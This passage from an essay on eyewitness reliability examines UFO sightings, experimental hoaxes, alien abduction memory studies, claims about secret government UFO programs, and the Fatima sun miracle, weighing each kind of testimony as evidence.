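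Tim Ley, whose account became the best known, first suspected military helicopters but dropped the idea because the lights kept too perfect a pattern. He then saw a dark V, with arms some 700 feet long, pass about 100 feet overhead at roughly 30 miles an hour. At that speed it would have taken about two and a half hours to get from Prescott to Phoenix. The sighting times in the two places imply 300 to 400 miles an hour, a normal cruising speed for jets. An amateur astronomer saw through a telescope that the lights were on aircraft, and several witnesses with military or aviation experience also identified them as planes. Bullard concludes that five military aircraft flew over in a V at 20,000 feet with their landing lights on.

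Two illusions can explain why witnesses reported a solid craft. In a contrast effect, bright lights make the sky around them look darker and drown out faint stars, as if something were blocking them. In a contour illusion, the eye joins separate points into a single shape. Together, these illusions can make five lights look like a black V with sharp edges, so a witness who said that the stars disappeared behind it was honestly describing how it looked.

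Once witnesses had decided what they were seeing, they interpreted later details to fit. One of the planes apparently lagged behind and then caught up. In nine accounts, witnesses took this as a separate object breaking formation. In three others, they thought a light had left a large craft and come back.

Neither percentage is a true rate, because people who recognized the planes had little reason to publish an account. But if people did mistake such a formation for a craft 37 percent of the time, a report of a craft would be at most 2.7 times as likely from someone who saw a craft as from someone who saw planes. Reports of separate lights would be stronger evidence for planes, because a huge solid object passing low overhead should seldom look like separate lights with stars between them.

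Publicity may have increased the share of witnesses who reported a craft. In accounts from 1997, 17 witnesses (32 percent) reported a solid object and 33 (63 percent) reported separate lights. In accounts from later years, 27 (38 percent) reported a solid object and 36 (51 percent) reported separate lights. Bullard suspects that the popular picture of a giant boomerang influenced the later witnesses, though he calls the trends minor. They are too small to prove much, because even if publicity had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large in reports of a solid object about half the time, and in reports of separate lights about one time in five. The later accounts also came from different people, so we can't tell from the shift whether anyone's memory changed. People who thought they had seen a spaceship may have been more eager to come forward years afterward.

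Bullard had hoped for a different verdict on the case, but in *What Went Wrong* he conceded that ufologists had carefully investigated three of their most promising cases and still reached the wrong answer. In *Appendix A*, a longer study of the Phoenix Lights, he admits that his explanation has failed to persuade many readers.

### Hoaxes at Warminster

Some British UFO enthusiasts set out to test witnesses after discovering how badly they had fooled themselves. Simpson and Raine (2001), in *An Account of Experimental UFO Hoaxing*, recall that their group formed in 1967 with about ten members, average age around 19, who believed that something strange was flying around. On their second night of watching from a hill in Sussex, they saw up to six lights dancing and changing color. Their photographs showed no more than two lights in any frame, barely above the horizon. A week later they returned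 and saw car headlights on a distant hill that had been invisible in the earlier weather. Without the photographs, they write, they would have rejected that explanation.

In June 1969, a helium-filled plastic bag carrying battery-powered bulbs was floated past a crowd of watchers near Warminster, an English town famous for its UFOs. The watchers generally rated it the best sighting ever made there. Some described a metallic object with portholes, and someone claimed telepathic contact with it.

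The best-documented hoax followed on 28 March 1970. At 11 p.m., physicist David Simpson stood on the hill opposite about 30 watchers and shone a purple spotlight toward them for five seconds, turned it off for five, and turned it on again for 25. Skeptic's *Ultraterrestrials*, a review of a book on UFO culture, reports that the witnesses got the light's shape and color right but thought the event lasted about four times as long as it did. They also thought the light moved and was in the air rather than on the hillside. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The UFO that wasn't*, eyewitnesses later added a red light inside the purple glow and said the object had drifted over the town.

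An accomplice at the scene sounded a fake magnetic detector when the light came on. Another pretended to photograph the light, using film that already held the hoaxers' pictures of a very different UFO. The hoaxers had left clues for investigators, such as street lamps missing from one frame. Experienced ufologists still declared the photographs genuine. Pierre Guérin, a French astrophysicist, explained the mismatch by proposing that the object gave off ultraviolet light, which the film recorded but the eye could not see. When Simpson publicly pointed out the anomalies, two leading members of the British UFO Research Association replied that a hoaxer would not have made such mistakes.

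For a BBC visit in 1972, a group of hoaxers sent up two small balloons, each carrying a bulb and a timed flashbulb. UFO watchers signaled to them with torches and motorcycle headlamps, and took the flashes for replies. The hoaxers then confessed on television, but the ufologist Rex Dutta refused to believe them. The hoaxers repeated the launch the next weekend, in worse weather, and Dutta said the lights were nothing like the ones from the week before.

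### What belief contributed

Simpson and Raine conclude that people tend to see what they want or expect to see. Their hoaxes are weaker evidence for this than the pair suggest, because nearly everyone on the hill was a UFO enthusiast. Nobody showed the same lights to people with no interest in UFOs, who might have made many of the same mistakes. For example, a stationary light in the dark often seems to drift, whatever the viewer believes. *Experimental Hoaxing* (Rogerson, 2012) called for a new series of hoaxes, which would be more informative if the organizers put enthusiasts on one hill and indifferent people on another, and collected written accounts from both groups before anyone compared notes.

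Belief clearly mattered more when people judged the evidence afterward. Investigators could study the Warminster photographs at leisure, so darkness and surprise cannot explain why they accepted them as genuine. They also argued that a hoaxer would have made fewer mistakes, so the mistakes that should have changed their conclusion did not. They reasoned like healers who see a continuing illness as a healing that has not yet appeared.

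At least one Zond IV witness wrote that she "really wanted to see a UFO". She signaled to the objects in Morse code with a flashlight, and reported that she later felt an overpowering urge to sleep and that her dog whimpered between two trash cans. Hartmann did not compare witnesses who believed in UFOs with those who didn't, so we don't know how typical she was.

People also saw flying machines in similar lights long before anyone had heard of flying saucers. On 9 February 1913 a procession of meteors crossed Canada and the northeastern United States, and the astronomer C. A. Chant published accounts from nearly 150 witnesses. One thought of "a giant flying machine". Another compared the meteors to an airplane or airship with two tiers of lights along its sides. A third thought it was an airplane with its headlights on, but kept watching and realized after a minute or so that it was a meteor.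 Hartmann calls the tendency to imagine a vehicle around a group of lights the "airship effect". It doesn't require a belief in aliens, although popular culture influences what kind of vehicle people imagine.

Ordinary expectations also misled witnesses, in ways that didn't depend on wanting to see a spaceship. People used to aircraft tend to assume that moving lights are a few miles away at most, which may be why 13 of the Zond IV reports placed the debris much too near. Ley ruled out aircraft because he expected to see them shift relative to one another.

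While working on the Colorado project, Hartmann saw a gray disk from an airliner, flying past in the opposite direction. It shook him enough that he began taking notes. Then he saw a distant airliner moving the same way, and when his own plane banked, that airliner began to look like a gray disk too. The exhaust from one of his plane's engines was blurring the view. He wrote that if the plane had not banked, he would have reported an object he could not identify, not a flying saucer. An enthusiast might have reported the same disk as a spacecraft.

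### Observation and interpretation

Bullard argues that mass sightings like these support our everyday trust in witnesses. In his view, witnesses usually see something real and report its visible features, but often misjudge its size, height, speed and nature. If so, a listener should doubt the witness's interpretation much more than the description.

A small light nearby and a large one far away can look alike, so a witness who can't identify a light cannot tell its distance by looking. Estimates of its size and speed depend on that distance, so a witness who misjudges the distance will get them wrong too. Hartmann found that Zond IV witnesses agreed fairly well on how large the objects looked, but their estimates of true size, distance and speed were typically off by more than a factor of ten. Only four of the 12 people who filled in the Air Force's form said they could not judge the speed.

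The physicist R. V. Jones described a wartime problem that was solved by separating good from bad information in this way. Two physicists, one British and one American, were each trying to work out from sailors' reports how the Germans laid mines at sea. One of them talked to the sailors and found that their distances and bearings were unreliable, but that they could correctly say whether a mine had been to port or to starboard. He solved the problem using only the port-or-starboard reports, while the other physicist got confused by the rest of the data.

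The same approach applies to Ley's report, which is good evidence that a V of lights passed over Phoenix but very weak evidence that anything solid connected them.

The two parts cannot always be separated so neatly. An articulate woman who seemed to be a careful observer telephoned Hartmann about the Tucson re-entry. She said that the object had fallen between her and some mountains a few miles away, and that she had seen it against their slopes. This was impossible, although it sounds like plain description. The Warminster watchers were also wrong about basic matters such as whether the light moved. *Conclusions and Recommendations for Further Work*, from another part of the Condon Report, notes that even experienced observers greatly overestimate the height of objects near the horizon. An object one degree up may seem to be three degrees up or more.

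Bullard's rule therefore works best for the number of lights, their color, their rough arrangement and whether they made a sound. It also works for movement when the lights cross a large part of the sky. If the witness saw a single light near the horizon at night, a listener should discount even the claim that it moved.

### Reports from trained observers

Bullard collected 697 unexplained sightings from 1943 to 2015 by people he considers elite observers: military personnel, civilian pilots and airport staff, scientists, engineers, and lookouts such as forest fire watchers. He compared them with 102 sightings by the same kinds of people that turned out to have ordinary causes. The unexplained objects were more often disks and more often maneuvered. In 44 percent of the unexplained cases, the object certainly or probably shot away at tremendous speed at the end.

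These features were even more common in the 100 cases he judged best. The different groups of observers also gave fairly similar descriptions. Bullard argues that if the reports were only unrelated mistakes, their features should be scattered at random. He takes the pattern as a hint that at least a few observers saw a real and unknown phenomenon.

The way he selected the cases could produce this pattern even if no unknown phenomenon was involved. A sighting counts as unexplained only if investigators cannot match it to something ordinary. Balloons and planets do not shoot away at tremendous speed, so a report of an object doing so is likely to remain unexplained even if the witness was mistaken.

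Suppose 1,000 pilots see balloons, and 50 of them wrongly report a sudden departure. Investigators identify the balloon in 900 of the 950 accurate reports, but in none of the 50 mistaken ones. Half of the 100 unexplained reports then describe a sudden departure, while none of the explained reports do. A commenter on loldrup's *Using Bayes to dismiss fringe phenomena* noted that inaccurate reports can leave some sightings unidentified even when every cause is ordinary.

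The 100 best cases add less support than they seem to. Bullard chose those he considered the most promising examples of genuine UFOs. His criteria, which included independent witnesses and a moderate duration, were sensible, but he knew what the reports described when he chose them. Someone who already suspects that real UFOs depart suddenly may find a report more promising if it includes a sudden departure. Bullard acknowledges that bias in the sample and popular stereotypes might explain the similarities, but replies that sudden departures are not part of the popular image of UFOs.

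Similar descriptions can also come from a shared illusion, as they did in Phoenix. In 1948 two airline pilots, Chiles and Whitted, reported a wingless, cigar-shaped craft with two rows of bright windows and flames coming from the back. UFO writers treated this as a classic case because the witnesses were professionals. Hartmann pointed out that the pilots' description closely matches the least accurate descriptions of Zond IV, and that they could well have seen a meteor.

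Allan Hendry investigated UFO reports for a research center in the 1970s. He took cases as they came in, so his results are a fairer test. According to a review in Skeptical Inquirer (1980), he hoped to find real anomalies but left only 8.6 percent of 1,307 cases unexplained. Simpson and Raine report that his unexplained cases had the same mixture of characteristics as the explained ones, the opposite of what Bullard found. By the review's calculation, Hendry had less than three hours for the average case, so with more time he might have explained some of the roughly 112 that remained.

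Training may make witnesses more reliable, depending on what they trained to do. Pilots learn to recognize other aircraft and report their positions, but may have little practice recognizing falling satellites or odd camera effects. LilWabbit's forum thread *The Scientific Weight of Eyewitness Testimony* describes how an F-16 pilot, Chris Lehto, was amazed by a Navy video in which an object seemed to accelerate out of view. He later accepted that the camera might have lost its lock on the object, and said his first assumption had "caged his brain".

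Bullard's study cannot show how often trained observers make such mistakes, because it does not include everything they identified correctly. Researchers could find out by collecting every pilot's report of a known event, such as a satellite re-entry, and counting how many describe maneuvers that never happened. If almost none did, the sudden departures in Bullard's files would be much harder to explain as errors.

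## Alien abduction accounts and claims of secret UFO programs

When a satellite burns up over several states, investigators can compare what people reported with what was in the sky. They can't do this for a woman who says aliens took her from her bed, or for an officer who says colleagues told him about captured spacecraft. So nobody can directly measure how often such stories are false. But researchers can trace how a story came about and ask whether the same steps would have produced it even if nothing had happened.

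### From a bad night to a detailed memory

Many abduction accounts begin with someone waking before dawn, unable to move. They may feel electricity running through their body, hear buzzing, and glimpse figures in the half-dark. McNally (2012), in *Explaining "Memories" of Space Alien Abduction and Past Lives*, identifies this as sleep paralysis. The body is paralyzed during dreaming sleep, which keeps people from acting out their dreams. Occasionally a person wakes before the paralysis ends and still sees parts of the dream. Most episodes end within a minute or so. At least 15 percent of people have had one, and very few of them attribute it to aliens.

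People who don't know about sleep paralysis have to choose among the explanations they know. Times Higher Education's *Take me to your leading scholars* describes a man who considered aliens but thought the figures he had seen were too tall. He then considered a repressed memory of childhood sexual abuse, and after that a spiritual experience, but he doubted that angels would wear hoods. He tentatively returned to the alien explanation, and an abduction researcher confirmed it for him.

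According to *Psychological aspects of the alien contact experience*, by French, Santomauro and colleagues, many ufologists treat waking up paralyzed as a sign of abduction even in people who remember no aliens. Some of the people McNally's group interviewed explained the missing memory by suggesting that the aliens had erased it. With that explanation, remembering nothing no longer counts as evidence against an abduction.

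The next step is often hypnosis. Eight of ten abductees in one of McNally's studies had attended sessions in which mental health professionals who specialized in alien abduction helped them "recover" what happened after they woke. The professionals often asked leading questions, and their clients came away with detailed memories of medical examinations on spaceships and programs to breed human-alien hybrids. Susan Clancy, a psychologist who worked with McNally, told Reason magazine that hypnosis makes false memories more likely.

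The hypnotist's expectations matter here as much as the client's. If an investigator who believes in abductions elicits abduction memories from nearly every client who once woke up paralyzed, such a memory is almost no evidence that aliens took that client. Yet the client hears an expert confirm the suspicion, and the investigator counts the memory as another case.

This account has gaps. McNally relied on what abductees told him years later and did not observe their sleep in a laboratory, although he reports that they brought up the paralysis without prompting. Some people recovered their memories without a hypnotist, after reading a book or watching a film. Nobody has counted how many people go to such a hypnotist and remember nothing. McNally says he doesn't know whether any of the steps is essential.

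Skeptics can have similar experiences. In Scientific American, the professional skeptic Michael Shermer described how he was badly short of sleep during a long-distance bicycle race and mistook his support crew for aliens. He believed they had left their craft and abducted him for 90 minutes.

### A test of memory

Clancy, McNally and colleagues (2002), in *Memory Distortion in People Reporting Abduction by Aliens*, tested whether people who report memories of alien abduction make more errors about things an experimenter can check. Participants listened to 20 lists of related words, such as "sour", "candy" and "sugar". They wrote down the words they remembered from each list, and at the end they went through a longer set of words and picked out the ones they had heard. The researchers counted how often people remembered a word like "sweet", which fits the list but wasn't on it.

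| Group | People | Falsely recalled the missing word | Falsely recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had recovered memories of an abduction | 11 | 29% | 67% |
| Believed in their abduction but didn't remember it | 9 | 29% | 59% |
| Denied any abduction | 13 | 14% | 42% |

A gap this large between the two groups of abductees and the people who denied any abduction would rarely arise by chance. All three groups remembered the real words about equally well. McNally later wrote that abductees made both kinds of error about twice as often as the comparison group, which is right for recall but too high for recognition.

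Believers who remembered no abduction made nearly as many errors as those who did. The errors are therefore associated with believing in an abduction, and don't by themselves explain why only some believers acquire memories. The percentages also don't measure how often abduction reports are false, because remembering "sweet" after hearing "candy" and "sugar" is a much smaller mistake than remembering a spaceship. Clancy and colleagues suggest that in both mistakes, a person keeps the gist of a real experience and adds details from elsewhere.

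A believer could reply that a real abduction might damage memory. Clancy and her co-workers had not screened participants for other traumas, and they acknowledged the problem. They answered that in other studies, trauma victims who make these errors also forget more of the real words, and the abductees did not.

The finding has not held up consistently. French and his colleagues gave a similar test to 19 British people who reported contact with aliens and 19 others of the same age and sex. They found practically no difference in false recall. The contact group made more false recognitions, but chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The researchers had predicted a clear difference, so they were reporting against their own expectations. However, their contact group was broader than Clancy's and included people whose experiences were partly repeated UFO sightings. As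 the researchers had expected, the contact group reported more sleep paralysis than the comparison group.

### Real fear without a real event

Some therapists have taken a patient's distress while recalling a trauma as evidence that the trauma happened. McNally, Lasko and colleagues (2004), in *Psychophysiological Responding During Script-Driven Imagery in People Reporting Abduction by Space Aliens*, tested how strongly people who report being abducted react when they recall it. Ten of them each supplied material for five 30-second recordings: two about their reported encounters with aliens, and one each about another very stressful event, a happy event and a neutral one, such as mowing the lawn. They listened and imagined each scene while instruments recorded their heart rate, sweating and facial muscle tension. Twelve people who denied any abduction listened to the same recordings.

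Compared with these listeners, the abductees reacted more strongly to the alien and stressful recordings than to the happy and neutral ones. Their hearts sped up by an average of 7.8 beats per minute during the alien scenes, compared with 7.9 for 72 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who heard about their own traumas in earlier research. The abductees sweated more than those patients, but their facial muscles tensed less.

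If people react this way both to events that happened and to events that didn't, the reaction has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence that the event happened. But it is good evidence against a prank, since few people can make their hearts race on demand for a story they don't believe. McNally and colleagues likewise wrote that the reactions reflect how much a memory matters to someone and not necessarily whether it is true.

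Believers complained, correctly, that the Harvard researchers had assumed the abductions were false. Neither experiment tests whether aliens abduct people. McNally replied that both explanations are possible in principle, but accepting abductions would mean rejecting a great deal of astronomy, physics and biology. This is an argument from a low prior, like Hume's general argument against miracles. The conclusion that sincere people can "remember" things that never happened requires weaker assumptions. The same group also studied people who claimed to remember past lives, including one who claimed to have been a polar bear. Anyone who believes the abductees but not that person already accepts this conclusion.

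### John Mack's case for the accounts

John Mack, a Pulitzer Prize-winning psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, was the most eminent defender of the abductees. In his 1994 book *Abduction*, he argued that the accounts agreed in detail, that the people giving them were seldom mentally ill, and that their emotions suited real events. He also pointed to unexplained marks on their bodies and to UFO sightings by other people at the time. Mack had not started out as a believer. "That data operated like sulfuric acid on my worldview", he said in a documentary that Discover quotes.

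McNally's interviews support Mack's view that the abductees were sane. He found them bright and pleasant, and on average neither depressed nor anxious, though they had vivid imaginations and unusual beliefs. For example, 60 percent believed in astrology, compared with 25 percent of the control group.

The agreement between accounts is weaker evidence. Earman argued that shared films can explain it, and sleep paralysis can too. According to McNally, Clancy found that the aliens and spaceships in people's accounts changed over the years along with those in Hollywood films. Unexplained marks on the body would be evidence only if people who report abductions had more of them than other people. UFO sightings by others would be much better evidence if those witnesses had recorded the time and place before they heard the abduction story.

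Mack's change of mind is evidence that he didn't begin by looking for aliens. But he had only heard people describe abductions, and he later hypnotized people himself. The medical school opened an inquiry because it worried that he was unintentionally encouraging false memories. Its panel urged him to consult other scholars and to stop using hypnosis to recover memories.

The first episodes terrified abductees, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for how their stories begin, but it may help explain why people keep believing them. When McNally asked abductees whether they would rather not have been abducted, 90 percent said that on balance they were glad it had happened. Many felt it had deepened their spiritual lives, and some were proud that the aliens had chosen them for breeding.

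### What David Grusch saw and what others told him

Claims of secret UFO programs usually come from people with good jobs and no gaps in their memory. On 26 July 2023 David Grusch, a retired Air Force major and former intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that the United States was hiding a long-running program to retrieve and copy crashed UFOs. Grusch had worked on the military's task force for unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current official term for UFOs. The Pentagon denied his claim, according to PBS's *Whistleblower tells Congress the U.S. is concealing 'multi-decade' program that captures UFOs* (2023).

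| What Grusch testified | His basis for it |
|---|---|
| He interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years | His own experience |
| Officials denied him access to the program | His own experience |
| Witnesses shared photographs and official documents with him | He received them, but others vouched for what they showed |
| The government has craft of non-human origin | What others told him |
| The government recovered "non-human" biological matter | What others told him |

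WHYY's *U.S. recovered non-human ‘biologics’ from UFO crash sites, former intel official says* reported that Grusch said he had not personally seen any alien craft or bodies. Everything he reported from his own experience could be true even if no alien craft exists, since officials also refuse access to ordinary weapons programs. He risked prosecution if he lied under oath, which is a reason to think he was sincere but doesn't guarantee that his sources were right.

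How much the 40 witnesses strengthen Grusch's claim depends on whether they learned of the craft independently. Grusch said some of his sources had direct knowledge, but he could not name them in public. Good Morning America reported that he told the subcommittee he had given the information to the intelligence committees and an inspector general. The public therefore can't tell how many separate sources he had, or how many of the people he interviewed knew of no such program.

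### The Pentagon's account of how the story spread

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates UFO reports, interviewed about 30 people who claimed to know of hidden alien technology or of UFOs interfering with nuclear sites. In its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), AARO concluded that none of them had firsthand knowledge of the alleged programs, and that the modern story came largely from a group of people who had worked together since at least 2009. It called this "circular reporting", in which people repeat a claim to one another until it seems to have several sources.

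Many members of the group had been involved in or supported a Defense Intelligence Agency program on advanced aerospace technology, whose contractor also did paranormal research. When the agency canceled the program in 2012, its supporters proposed that the Department of Homeland Security run a successor, KONA BLUE, to study any alien craft the government turned out to be hiding. The department rejected the proposal and never received any craft. Yet some interviewees later told AARO that KONA BLUE had been a secret program to conceal the recovery of non-human remains. They took KONA BLUE as evidence of hidden craft, though it had been proposed because its supporters already believed in such craft.

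Something similar happened in 2021, when members of the group got an existing intelligence program expanded to include reverse-engineering UFOs. The program had recovered nothing by the time officials shut it down. An insider who said that the government had a classified program to reverse-engineer UFOs would have been correct, even though the program never had any UFOs to study.

AARO also looked into individual claims. One interviewee said a former officer had described touching an alien spacecraft. The officer didn't remember the conversation, but said he had once touched an F-117 stealth fighter and might have mentioned that. Another interviewee had overheard that "aliens" were watching a materials test, but a test unit at that base had a nickname with alien connotations. A metal sample supposedly from a crashed spacecraft turned out to be an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium. In a briefing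 text published by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, AARO said most people had repeated the claims without malice.

These findings differ in strength. Any competent laboratory could repeat the metal analysis. The F-117 explanation is a guess about a conversation that one of the two men can't remember. AARO identified people only by number, so outsiders can't check who heard what from whom, or whether Grusch's sources belonged to the group. AARO also didn't hear Grusch's own evidence, though it recorded in a separate memo that it had repeatedly invited him to an interview.

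The journalist Michael Shellenberger told Congress that AARO's report was full of factual errors and poor references, some of them to Wikipedia. His *Written Testimony Shellenberger* (2024) also quotes Christopher Mellon, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, who called the report "error-ridden". The report does contain mistakes. For example, it dates Kenneth Arnold's 1947 sighting, which gave rise to the term "flying saucer", to 23 June instead of 24 June. The Debrief (2024) objected that Congress had asked for a history of UFOs in government records and received a history of flawed investigations. Such errors are a reason to check AARO's work, but they aren't evidence that the alloy came from a spacecraft.

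Official conclusions can circulate too. An email in *Media Engagement Invitation* (Gough, 2024) shows that the Pentagon invited selected reporters to a briefing before the report came out. The Debrief complained that several major outlets then repeated the findings without checking them.

### Security clearances and official denials

A security clearance makes some people better witnesses, because they know things about the programs they work on that outsiders don't. But a clearance usually gives access only to particular programs. Someone who hears code names and fragments of conversation about other programs can easily misunderstand them, and secrecy keeps colleagues from correcting the mistake. AARO thought this had happened to many of its interviewees.

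Security clearance vetting is meant to establish whether someone can keep secrets, not whether they can recognize alien technology, so it does little to offset a witness's commitment to a theory about UFOs. A listener should ask what the witness had permission to see and whether they saw it.

A security clearance can even expose someone to planted stories. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that for decades, Air Force officers had given some new commanders of secret programs a picture of a supposed flying saucer and told them their work involved copying its technology. Many of the commanders never learned that the story was false. The defense secretary's office ordered the practice to stop in 2023. The newspaper also reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel had given fake saucer photographs to a bar owner near Area 51, a secret base in Nevada, to hide work on stealth aircraft.

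An officer who had received such a briefing could truthfully testify that superiors had shown him evidence of an alien craft and sworn him to secrecy. He would need no prior belief in UFOs, and he would have heard the story because of his rank and clearance. It isn't publicly known whether Grusch's sources included any such officer. AARO's 2024 report blamed a circle of believers and did not publicly disclose that officers had also been spreading false stories.

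Official denials need the same test. Almost every official would deny having an alien program if none existed, but most officials who knew about a real one would also deny it, because they would have to keep it secret. If nine in ten of them would, a denial favors "no program" by only about 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A signed statement is somewhat stronger evidence if the official could be punished for lying in it.

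The government's record also gives grounds for caution. In 1953 a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists proposed a public "debunking" campaign to reduce the number of UFO reports. Project Grudge, an Air Force investigation that began in 1949, did not at first allow its staff to classify a sighting as unknown, so its label "explained" carried no information. Edward Ruppelt, who took over in 1951, introduced an "unknown" category and said he had removed three people for being too strongly for or against an extraterrestrial explanation.

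AARO is part of the accused department, and its former director, according to Shellenberger, dismissed the subject as a rumor-based religion. Its general assurances therefore deserve less trust. There is much less reason to doubt its admission that an intelligence program had taken on a UFO mission without good reason, because that admission embarrassed the government. AARO also judged that most unsolved sightings would prove ordinary if investigators had better data. That may well be right, but AARO inferred it from past cases without establishing what the unsolved sightings were.

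### The files released in 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon began releasing UFO files from several federal agencies, some dating back to the late 1940s (ABC News, *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies*, 2026). A sixth batch in September included documents on a secretive military program that studied aerospace threats (CBS News, *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program*, 2026). The eighth, released on 20 November, contained three videos from the Middle East and many documents (Anderson, *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, 2026).

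By August, after five batches of files, AARO still reported no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology, and hundreds of cases remained unresolved (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). An unexplained case is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The files also show no captured spacecraft, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the department accused of hiding one helps decide what to release.

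The releases may also produce new sightings. Ruppelt noticed in the 1950s that reports rose after official press events about UFOs.

Many of the documents are collections of testimony. According to *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (Richardson, 2026), the November batch contains a 1952 CIA evaluation of hundreds of "flying saucer" reports, 250 of them from July of that year. The evaluation confirms that people sent in those reports, as the accountants confirmed for Harry Edwards's letters, but not that the reports were true.

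## The sun miracles of Fatima and Medjugorje

On 13 October 1917, tens of thousands of people at Fátima looked at the sky, and many reported that the sun spun, changed color and dropped toward the earth. Some of them had expected to see nothing. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics center, notes that observatories around the world reported nothing unusual, so the sun itself did not move. Either some other light near Fátima looked like a moving sun, or the witnesses' eyes produced the apparent movement.

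### What the children had announced

Lúcia dos Santos, aged ten, spoke for the three children. On 14 July she told her parish priest that she had asked the lady for a miracle so that everyone would believe, and that the lady had promised one in three months. The priest's notes, printed in the *Seleção de documentos (1917-1930)*, a collection of early documents on Fátima, do not mention the sun. Before October, Lúcia also said that Saint Joseph would come to bring peace to the world and that Christ would bless the people.

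The pilgrims therefore knew when and where to come, but not what would happen. Some guessed it would happen in the sky. In Alburitel, about ten miles away, villagers blackened pieces of glass over candles so they could watch the sun.

### Avelino de Almeida's two reports

By 1917 Portugal had been a republic for seven years. Santuário de Fátima's edition of the documents, *Documentação Crítica de Fátima* (2013), describes how the new government expelled the Jesuits, dissolved the religious orders and banned religious teaching in primary schools. That July, a correspondent of the Lisbon daily *O Século* suggested that someone had invented the apparitions to turn a mineral spring into a second Lourdes.

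In October O Século sent Avelino de Almeida, who treated the pilgrimage with some irony. He asked a boy whether he had seen the Lady yet, and quoted the reply that there was nothing up there but stones, carts, cars, animals and people. His report, *Coisas espantosas! Como o sol bailou ao meio dia em Fátima* (1917), ran on the front page two days after the event. Gil (2022) points out in *Fátima no Backoffice* that it was the only story with an exclamation mark on a page that also carried news of the world war.

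Almeida described heavy rain that stopped shortly before the expected miracle. The crowd, which calm observers put at 30,000 to 40,000, turned toward the sun, which was clear of cloud and looked like a plate of dull silver. People could look straight at it without effort. Then a great shout of "Miracle!" went up. The sun trembled and moved abruptly before the crowd's "dazzled eyes", or, as the peasants put it, "danced".

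He described the dull disc in his own voice, but he presented the dance as something the crowd saw and borrowed the peasants' word for it. He had only heard from people he trusted that the freethinkers present were impressed.

Two weeks later Almeida was more direct. The Spectator Australia quotes him as writing in a magazine that the sun "began to dance", and that he would affirm only what he saw and leave the rest to science and the Church. According to Catholics Striving for Holiness, a devotional website, the anticlerical press had attacked him in the meantime. Standing by a story that embarrasses one's own side is good evidence of honesty, but by then he had heard many other people describe the dance. His first report is better evidence of what he saw himself, and it most clearly supports the claim that the sun looked dim.

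Other reluctant witnesses doubted the children but not the Church. Luís de Vasconcelos, a lawyer in the nearby town of Ourém, was sure he would see nothing. When he saw the sun, he cried "I believe" three times, and he wrote that he would have converted on the spot if he had not already been a Catholic.

Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer and politician, gave evidence against the miracle despite his faith. He had been awed at Fátima, but soon afterward he looked at the sun through broken cloud and reported the same colors and rotation. Evan Harkness-Murphy, in *Your Lady of Fatima*, adds that Pinto Coelho attributed the event to suggestion from the beginning. Defenders of the miracle reply that he was playing devil's advocate, and that a woman who saw something similar a week after Fátima thought it much less impressive. Even so, a Catholic had little reason to invent an observation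 that made the miracle look ordinary.

### Muse's case for a miracle

In 2025 Ethan Muse, a recent convert to Catholicism, argued online that the event was a genuine miracle. Harkness-Murphy disagreed, and the blogger Scott Alexander then wrote a 30,000-word investigation, according to *Things I Learned from the Fatima Discourse™*. Muse later debated the Anglican philosopher Dustin Crummett. *A Clash of Titans*, a review by someone who knows both men, sets out the arguments.

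Muse first points out that the children named the day in advance. Nearly everyone who left an account, including people who had hoped to expose a fraud, reported that the sun behaved strangely. Believers might have imagined it, but Muse thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if believers and skeptics all had the same powerful illusion at the promised time. He concludes that God put a second light in the sky. A light close to Fátima would also explain why observatories noticed nothing.

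The writer Hanania observed that the size of the crowd was a large part of what impressed Alexander. Far fewer people left testimony, however. According to *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, at least a hundred accounts survive, and only two or three of those witnesses said they did not see the miracle. These accounts are not a random sample, because Church officials asked for statements from trustworthy or prominent people, and people who saw nothing had little to report.

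The witnesses were not independent either. They stood under the same clouds and heard the same shout, and Almeida reported that they immediately asked one another what they had seen. Most said the sun had trembled or danced. Others said it had spun like a firework wheel or come so low that it almost scorched the earth, and some said they had seen the Virgin's smiling face.

Expectation probably supplied some of these details. Lúcia had told her priest in August about Saint Joseph and the Child Jesus, and one woman heard a couple with binoculars say they could see the same two figures near the sun. Another witness described a group of people moving inside the disc and said that "the child" later explained who they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* (2025) quotes both accounts.

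Lúcia's other prediction failed. That afternoon she announced that the war was over and the soldiers would soon be home, but the war lasted another 13 months. Muse argued in the debate that the promise had depended on people doing penance and that Lúcia had misremembered it. Lúcia's cousin Jacinta gave a conditional version, but only six days later, when the war had obviously not ended. Anyone who treats the promised miracle as evidence in the children's favor should also count this failed prediction against them.

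Muse has some evidence that doesn't depend on testimony. Philippe Dalleur, a priest with a doctorate in applied sciences, analyzed the shadows in a photograph of the crowd and concluded that they came from a light much lower than the sun. If he is right, the photograph is better evidence than any number of witnesses. A mathematics student recreated the scene and found that very bright clouds could cause an error of 15 to 20 degrees in Dalleur's method. Dalleur replied that the original photograph has sharp shadows that the recreation lacks.

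### Strange suns elsewhere

Muse's argument from coincidence is much weaker if crowds often see the sun spin. Alexander found at least ten similar events, most of them connected with apparitions of Mary. Scene Wiki's *Benin City* reproduces a passage describing a gathering of about 10,000 people outside a church in Lubbock, Texas, in August 1988, where one woman saw the sun pulsate, spin, change color and seem to approach the earth. About a third of the crowd did not see the sun spin, according to Scene Wiki's *Lubbock*, though a real moving light should have been visible to all of them.

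A Catholic can reply that Mary worked these miracles too, but would find it harder to say so of an event at the Dhammakaya temple in Bangkok on 6 September 1998. About 20,000 Buddhists had gathered for a ceremony when someone cried out that the founder of their movement had appeared in the sky with the sun at his heart. People turned to look. One described a sun that rotated, flickered, turned gold, blue and orange, and was comfortable to look at for about 20 minutes before it became blinding again.

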